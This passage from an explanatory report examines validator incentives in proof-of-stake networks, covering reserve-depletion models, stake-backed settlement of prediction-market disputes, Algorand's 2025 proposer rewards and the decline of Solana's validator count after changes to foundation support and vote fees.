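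Proof of stake differs from mining because a second block costs almost nothing to make, while a miner would have to repeat the computation. If the network loses 10% of messages, a single block gets through 90% of the time, and at least one of two conflicting blocks gets through 99% of the time. The second block is therefore worth an extra 9 on a reward of 100 and an extra 18 on a reward of 200. A larger reward makes this infraction more tempting, so any penalty has to grow with it.

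Penalties can also push honest operators into worse habits. A careful operator may keep a backup machine in case the main one fails. If both run at once by mistake, they can sign conflicting blocks, and the operator can lose stake. *Blockchain Nash Dynamics and the Pursuit of Compliance* warns that operators may respond by giving up their backups, which makes outages more likely, or by not taking part at all.

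These results cover one participant changing its behavior at a time. Yeo and Zhang (2025) argue in *Rational Censorship Attack* that rational participants may also find it profitable to collude against the others.

### When the reserve runs down

So far the network could pay any reward it chose. Many proof-of-stake networks, including Cardano, pay validators partly from transaction fees and partly from a reserve of their own coins, which is meant to last until fees alone can cover the rewards. In *Reserve Depletion and Security Runway in Proof-of-Stake Systems*, Penna and Schneider (2026) ask how large that reserve has to be.

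In their model, identical validators decide how much to take part, and each one's costs rise faster than its participation. The network pays out a fixed fraction of the reserve in each period and may put some of the fees back into it. Security, s, is the validators' total participation. At the only equilibrium in which all validators do the same, it satisfies

A × s² = F × s + B × (coin price × reserve)

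F measures how much users will pay for transactions, minus the part of the fees that goes into the reserve. A combines the validators' costs with the rate at which fees fall as capacity grows, and B is roughly the fraction of the reserve that the network pays out per period. The variable s has an upper limit, where fees drop to zero.

The equation uses the reserve's value in ordinary money because validators pay their bills in ordinary money. Suppose A is 1, B is 0.01, the security target is 20, and no fees go into the reserve.

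| User demand (F) | Coin price | Coins needed in the reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1.00 | 20,000 |
| 10 | $0.50 | 40,000 |
| 15 | $1.00 | 10,000 |
| 20 | any | none |

A network with 30,000 coins at $1 and a demand of 10 has a security of 23, well above its target. If the price halves, security drops to 18 before the network spends any coins. If the price and demand stay the same, the reserve falls below 20,000 after about 40 periods, and the network misses its target with two thirds of its coins unspent. Penna and Schneider therefore argue that the date a reserve would run out is a poor guide to how long a network is safe.

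Security also grows more slowly than the reserve. With a demand of 10, quadrupling the reserve from 30,000 to 120,000 coins increases security from 23 to about 40, because each additional unit of participation costs a validator more than the last.

Penna and Schneider assume that validators cannot influence the coin's price. In practice, a visible fall in security could lower the price, which would reduce security further. Their validators also cannot attack, so s measures how much participation the network can pay for. A network that reaches its target of 20 could still have too many faulty participants.

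### Rewards for settling bets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a certain event happens, so somebody has to decide whether it did. On Polymarket, one of the largest, anyone can propose an outcome by posting a deposit. If someone else challenges the proposal, people who have staked a coin called UMA vote on it.

Votes of this kind can produce false results. In March 2025, Polymarket had a contract on whether Ukraine would accept an American minerals deal before April, with about $7 million in trading volume. The vote settled it as "yes" although no qualifying agreement existed. Traders can also profit from a false result. Once the true outcome is clear, someone could buy contracts on the losing side for almost nothing and then try to swing the vote.

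*The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design in which voters commit stake to each disputed market. A voter who backs a false result can lose that stake if a trusted reviewer later overturns the vote. The network accepts a market for voting only if the stake needed to control the vote is at least as large as the possible gain from a false result.

A system can have enough stake overall but too little taking part in a given vote. Voters have to read each market's rules and look for evidence, which takes more work for a disputed court ruling than for a football score. If the reward isn't worth that work, they stay out, as lazy nodes do.

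The reward can still be small. Suppose a false result would be worth $1 million and a majority of the stake decides the vote. The network needs about $2 million of committed stake. If 20 voters commit $100,000 each, spend $5 each on checking the evidence and share the reward equally, a reward of just over $100 is enough for all of them to join. This calculation leaves out the income they give up by locking their coins for a few days.

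Liu and colleagues tested their design in a simulation based on past Polymarket markets and UMA votes. For 99% of the markets that the network accepted, the necessary reward was at most about $20 if checking was cheap, about $120 under their main assumptions, and less than $500 if checking was expensive. The 99% excludes markets that failed to attract enough stake, although Liu and colleagues report that the design could support most disputed markets.

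These rewards are tiny compared with what Budish's basic condition requires, because there the running reward has to pay for all of the network's protection. In the settlement design, the reward only has to cover the cost of checking, and the fear of losing their stake keeps voters from lying. That fear depends on a reviewer who can recognize a false result and whom everyone trusts, and public blockchains were meant to work without such a person.

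## What happened when networks changed the reward or the cost?

Two proof-of-stake networks have recently changed what an operator gains by running a node, in opposite directions. Algorand began paying node operators in January 2025, while the Solana Foundation reduced the support that had kept many small validators in business. Neither change was a controlled experiment, and most of the figures come from the networks' own foundations or from companies that do business on them.

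### Algorand before it paid operators

Algorand's designers expected people who held a lot of the network's coin, ALGO, to run nodes without pay to protect their holdings. In quorum game terms, they relied on the public value, v. The cost looked low, since a suitable machine rents for $15 to $20 a month, according to the Algorand Foundation's *Algorand Staking Rewards*. But a node also needs someone to monitor it, spare capacity for busy periods and a plan for hardware failure. Because of these burdens, according to the Foundation's *Staking Rewards*, too few holders ran nodes to protect the network against well-financed attackers.

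Liao and colleagues report that in May 2022, only 361 of more than 1.7 million active Algorand accounts (0.02%) had recently taken part in consensus, but owners had registered about 1.6 billion of the 8.4 billion ALGO available (19%). This is roughly what one would expect if only large holders had enough at stake to bother. A single holder, the Algorand Foundation, owned 63.5% of the online stake at the end of 2024. The foundation holds a large reserve of coins and funds the network's development.

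Small holders did respond to payments that didn't require running a node. From 2021 until March 2025, the Algorand Foundation paid "governors" who committed coins and voted on proposals. Belotti (2025), in *Governance Rewards*, reports an average of 25,000 governors and 2.4 billion ALGO per voting period.

### The rewards of January 2025

Under the new rules, the account that proposes a block receives 10 ALGO plus half of the block's transaction fees. The 10 ALGO portion falls by 1% every million blocks. To qualify, an account must hold between 30,000 and 70 million ALGO and pay 2 ALGO to opt in. The Foundation takes no rewards on its own stake. These rules are much simpler than the IRS scheme, which would also have paid nodes for voting and relaying messages.

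The number of nodes rose immediately. The Algorand Foundation's *The Algo Insights Report* (2025) counts 1,398 at the end of December 2024 and 3,894 on 31 January, a rise of 179%. The Algorand Foundation's *Algo Insights Report* (2025) for February reports a further rise of 9.5%, which makes about 4,260.

Many did not stay, and the count fell to 3,189 by October and 2,613 by August 2026, according to the Algorand Foundation's *October 2025 Algo Insights Report* (2025) and *August 2026 Algo Insights Report* (2026). The August count is almost 40% below the peak but 87% above the number before the rewards.

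The number of online accounts, which are registered to vote, followed a similar path. Bonanno's *December 2025 Algo Insights Report* gives 897 at the start of 2025 and 1,726 at the end. The Algorand Foundation (2025) reported a 155% rise in the first quarter, which would put the count at about 2,290 at the end of March and mean that it fell by about a quarter by December.

Neither number is a count of people, because one machine can vote for several accounts, some machines follow the network without voting, and anyone with more than 70 million ALGO has to split it among accounts to earn rewards on all of it.

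The timing is good evidence that the reward caused the January jump, but three other things happened around then.

- **The coin's price.** Algorand's market value rose 151% in the last quarter of 2024, so 10 ALGO bought much more than it would have in September. But that rise came before the end of December, when there were still only 1,398 nodes. A higher price without a reward had not filled the network.
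- **The cost of joining.** In the same month, the Foundation released NodeKit, a tool that simplifies installing and running a node, and seven platforms began offering ways to stake through them. The reward rose and the cost fell together, and the figures cannot separate the two.
- **The end of governance rewards.** These stopped on 31 March 2025. Bonanno (2025), in *April 2025 Algo Insights Report*, reports that online stake rose by almost 20% in April and takes this as a sign of governors' loyalty. Holders who had just lost one income and wanted another would have done the same.

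### Community growth and the Foundation's withdrawal

Over 2025, total stake rose from 1.26 to 1.98 billion ALGO, and the share held by the community (everyone except the Foundation) rose from 36.5% to 80.2%. That share rose both because the community more than tripled its stake, from 460 million to about 1.59 billion ALGO, and because the Foundation cut its own from 800 million to about 390 million. The table shows how each change alone would have affected the community's share.

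| Case | Community stake | Foundation stake | Community share |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 460 million | 800 million | 36.5% |
| Only the Foundation withdraws | 460 million | 392 million | 54.0% |
| Only the community grows | 1,588 million | 800 million | 66.5% |
| Both (end of 2025) | 1,588 million | 392 million | 80.2% |

The share rose by 43.7 percentage points. Community growth accounts for 26 to 30 of those points and the withdrawal for the other 14 to 18, depending on which change one counts first. So the rewards account for at most about two thirds of the rise.

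The two changes also affected each other. An account's chance of proposing a block depends on its share of all the stake online, including the Foundation's. If the Foundation had kept its 800 million ALGO online, everyone else would have earned about 17% less at the end of 2025, and some of them might not have joined.

The withdrawal reduced the network's dependence on one organization but made outside attacks cheaper. At the end of 2025, a buyer who wanted a third of the total stake would have needed 990 million newly staked ALGO, compared with 1.19 billion if the Foundation's stake had still been in place.

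Almost all the growth came early. The community added 560 million ALGO in the first three months, 570 million in the next nine, and only about 40 million between December 2025 and August 2026. This pattern results when anyone can join and share a fixed reward. An account with the minimum of 30,000 ALGO could expect about 224 ALGO a month at launch but about 124 by August 2026, because more stake shared a slightly smaller bonus.

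Algorand shows no sign of the sudden collapse that the quorum game allows, even in the years without pay. But this is weak evidence against tipping, because the Foundation alone held 63.5% of the stake, close to the two thirds of votes that the protocol needs. The other participants never had to worry much about whether enough nodes would turn up.

### A falling coin price and small nodes

Algorand pays its rewards in ALGO, so a fall in the coin's price should hurt small nodes first and have little effect on large ones. The summer of 2026 provided a rough test of this prediction.

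Blockworks Advisory's *H1 2026 Half-Year Report* (2026), which the Algorand Foundation paid for, gives the deposits in Algorand's financial applications in both dollars and ALGO. Dividing the dollar figure by the ALGO figure gives a price of about 12.5 cents per coin in May and 8.5 cents in June. The price was still about 8.5 cents in August.

An account with 30,000 ALGO earned about $15.50 a month at the May price, enough for the cheapest rented machine. At the August price it earned $10.50, which is below the Foundation's cost range of $15 to $20. By then the break-even stake was between 43,000 and 57,000 ALGO.

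The number of nodes fell from 2,822 to 2,676 in July, according to the Algorand Foundation's *July 2026 Algo Insights Report* (2026). It fell again to 2,613 in August, for a total loss of 7.4% in two months. Stake hardly moved, going from 2.02 billion ALGO at the end of June to 2.07 billion in July and back to 2.02 billion in August. The models predict both results, because the nodes near the break-even point own few coins, and a staked coin earns the same number of new coins whatever its price.

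Two months of data is too little for a firm conclusion. The Foundation also released a major new version of the node software that summer, and operators who had lost interest may have left then instead of upgrading. Some small operators use a computer they already own and so pay less than $15.

A larger test will come when funding for the bonus ends. The Foundation planned to fund it for about 24 months, until early 2027, and the developers deliberately set it higher than transaction fees could support. In the first half of 2026, users paid only 277,000 ALGO in fees, half of which would go to proposers. Validators received 40.15 million ALGO, so more than 99% of their income was subsidy.

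On fees alone, at the August price, an account would need about 12 million ALGO to pay for a $15 machine. The Algorand Foundation's *Algorand's 2025 roadmap* (2025) states that fees do not give stakers enough incentive. It lists higher fee income, payments for the right to order transactions and newly created coins as possible replacements. Creating coins would break the limit of 10 billion ALGO. If nothing replaces the bonus, the joining rule predicts that most of the small operators who joined for the money will leave.

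### Solana's supported validators

Anyone may run a Solana validator without a minimum stake, but validators need powerful machines and, until October 2026, paid a fee for every vote they cast. *The Solana Foundation Delegation Program & the Challenges Facing Long-tail Validators*, an August 2024 analysis by Helius, an infrastructure company that runs its own validator, puts hardware at $350 a month or more and vote fees at an average of 1.4 SOL (Solana's coin) per epoch, a period of about two days. At the price of the time, about $143 per SOL, the vote fees came to roughly $36,500 a year, almost nine times the yearly cost of the cheapest machine.

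These fees were the same for every validator, and experienced operators estimated that it took 35,000 SOL of stake just to cover them.

Most validators did not have that much without help. The Solana Foundation delegated its own coins to them, which increased their voting weight. It matched the stake a validator attracted from others, up to 100,000 SOL, and delegated about another 30,000 SOL to each one. It also paid all of a new participant's vote fees for the first three months, then 75%, 50% and 25% over the next three quarters, and nothing after a year.

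In August 2024 this program supported 1,105 of the 1,525 validators, and 567 of them had attracted less than 1,000 SOL from anyone else. Helius estimates that without it, 897 validators could not have covered their vote fees.

In September 2024, the Foundation made its support less generous. It lowered the maximum commission that supported validators could charge from 7% to 5% and limited their cut of the tips that traders pay for favorable places in a block to 10%. One operator quoted in Blockworks' *The financial woes of small Solana validators* estimated that the break-even stake rose from about 40,000 to 65,000 SOL for a validator that paid its own vote fees. The break-even formula gives 56,000 SOL for the lower commission alone. The cap on tips, a falling coin price and quieter trading could account for the rest of the increase.

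In 2025 the Foundation announced that for each validator it added to the program, it would remove three long-standing ones with less than 1,000 SOL of outside stake. Blockworks' *Solana Foundation begins pruning validators from delegation program* reports an estimate that about 150 would lose their support. The rule applied regardless of how well the validators' machines performed.

Solana's validator count peaked at 2,564 in March 2023, according to Helius. By late January 2026 it had fallen 69% to 800, according to The Block's data in ForkLog's *Number of Solana Validators Falls to 2021 Levels* (2026). ForkLog attributes the decline mainly to shrinking support and the cost of voting.

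### How much of Solana's fall the support explains

The size of the fall roughly fits this explanation. Of the 1,525 validators in August 2024, 725 had left by January 2026, somewhat fewer than the 897 that depended on the Foundation to pay for their votes. But the network had already lost more than 1,000 validators between March 2023 and August 2024, before the lower commission cap and the removals. The Foundation's delegated stake had fallen from 100 million SOL in late 2020 to 51 million, which may explain part of the earlier loss.

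The price of SOL does not explain the change in the number of validators. SOL was worth about $15 in December 2022, after the exchange FTX collapsed, and nearly ten times as much in August 2024. A higher price makes it easier to pay for hardware in dollars, so the rise should have attracted validators. It does little to make vote fees easier to cover, because validators paid those fees in SOL and earned the income to cover them in SOL too.

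At that low price, as few as 183 validators were profitable in December 2022, according to an estimate cited by Helius, yet the number of validators peaked three months later. This is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of the joining rule. Some operators probably expected the price to recover, which the rule allows for. Others had reasons that don't appear in a validator's accounts. A company that sells access to Solana gets its customers' transactions through faster if it runs a validator, and a new team can use one to show its competence.

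Part of the decline may also be the loss of duplicates, meaning extra validators run by the same operator. The Foundation's original program, from December 2020, divided its stake among validators outside the group that together held a third of the total. An operator inside that group could qualify by splitting its stake among several validators. The later matching rules also rewarded splitting. An operator with 200,000 SOL of outside stake would receive about 130,000 SOL from the Foundation with one validator and about 260,000 with two, if both passed the identity checks. Kwon and colleagues' analysis predicts that payments per node will produce extra nodes, which will disappear when the payments stop. Nobody outside the companies involved knows how many of Solana's validators were duplicates.

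The departures changed the distribution of stake much less than the number of validators. In August 2024, the 1,105 supported validators had attracted only 6% of all stake from anyone but the Foundation, and the 19 largest validators held a third of the stake, enough to halt the network. By the third quarter of 2026, about half of the validators had left. Halting the network then took about 20 validators, according to Fidelity researchers cited in EconoTimes' *Solana Avoids Major Outage as Validator Stake Remains Concentrated* (2026). The network had become more concentrated between August 2023 and August 2024, when the number needed to halt it fell from 34 to 19.

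### A flat charge in place of vote fees

In October 2026 Solana moved to a new voting system, Alpenglow, in which votes are no longer transactions and so carry no fees. Each validator instead pays 0.8 SOL per epoch, which the network destroys. According to EconoTimes' *Solana (SOL) Validators Face 0.8 SOL Charge Each Epoch Under Alpenglow* (2026), validators first paid on 21 October. A validator that doesn't have enough SOL to pay cannot vote, propose blocks or earn rewards in the next epoch.

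The new charge is 43% below the average that Helius reported in 2024. If nothing else had changed, the stake needed to cover the cost of voting would have fallen from 35,000 to 20,000 SOL.

The change also ends a transfer from small validators to large ones. The network used to destroy half of each vote fee and give the other half to the validator that built the block, and validators with more stake build more blocks. With 800 validators each paying 1.4 SOL in vote fees per epoch, the block builders shared 560 SOL.

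| Validator's share of all stake | Net cost of voting under the old fees | Net cost under the new charge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.34 SOL | 0.8 SOL |
| 0.1% | 0.84 SOL | 0.8 SOL |
| 1% | a gain of 4.2 SOL | 0.8 SOL |

The break-even model therefore predicts that more small validators will survive than under the old fees. Six weeks is too short to check this, and the new voting system changed other things for operators at the same time. The charge is still a fixed cost, so an operator with several validators still has a reason to merge them.

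### What the counts leave out

All these figures measure how many nodes take part and how concentrated the stake is, not whether the participants are honest. Algorand's records would look the same whether 1% or 40% of the new stake belonged to an attacker.

We can infer little about faulty stake from the rise in Algorand's participation, because the published counts fit all of the following cases. Suppose the Foundation is honest and 10% of the community's stake was faulty at the end of 2024. The faulty share of all online stake was then 3.7%. If 10% of the community's new stake was also faulty, the share rose to 8% by the end of 2025. It more than doubled because the Foundation's stake had shrunk, even though the newcomers were as honest as the earlier community. If 54% of the new stake was faulty, the share reached one third.

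Algorand's developers expected the rewards to attract careless operators. An account with 30,000 ALGO proposes blocks so rarely that its absence might go undetected for a month. Its owner could switch the machine off every night and still make a profit. If the owners of a third of the stake did this at the same time, the network would stop. The developers added random challenges, which each account receives about once a day on average. An account that does not answer in time can be suspended, and must then pay the 2 ALGO again to earn rewards.

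The challenges deter laziness because answering them without running a node costs almost as much as running one. An attacker who is willing to lose money can still answer every challenge, stay registered and refuse to vote.

On Solana, costs have made honest validators more likely to fail together. Validators need fast connections to one another, so many of them use the same few data centers. On 12 August 2026, a routing failure cut off about 90 validators for 33 minutes. They were roughly a ninth of all validators, if the January count still held, but had more than a quarter of the votes. The stake offline was about 4.5 percentage points short of the third that would have stopped the network from finalizing blocks.

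There is also some direct evidence of misconduct. In a sandwich attack, someone who sees a user's order before it goes through buys ahead of it and sells after it, so the user pays more. In June 2024 the Solana Foundation expelled several validators from its delegation program for taking part in private channels that make such attacks possible. They lost the Foundation's stake but could still run validators.

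The money from these attacks can also help an operator grow. Marinade, a service that spreads its users' coins among validators, had begun to auction its stake to the highest bidders. An operator that earns an extra 0.5% a year on its stake from sandwich attacks could offer stakers an extra 0.3% and outbid an honest rival with the same costs. Blockworks reported accusations that Marinade's auction was rewarding validators that the Foundation had disqualified. If the accusations are true, cutting the Foundation's support and leaving small validators to compete for stake favored the less honest ones, an effect that the validator count doesn't measure.
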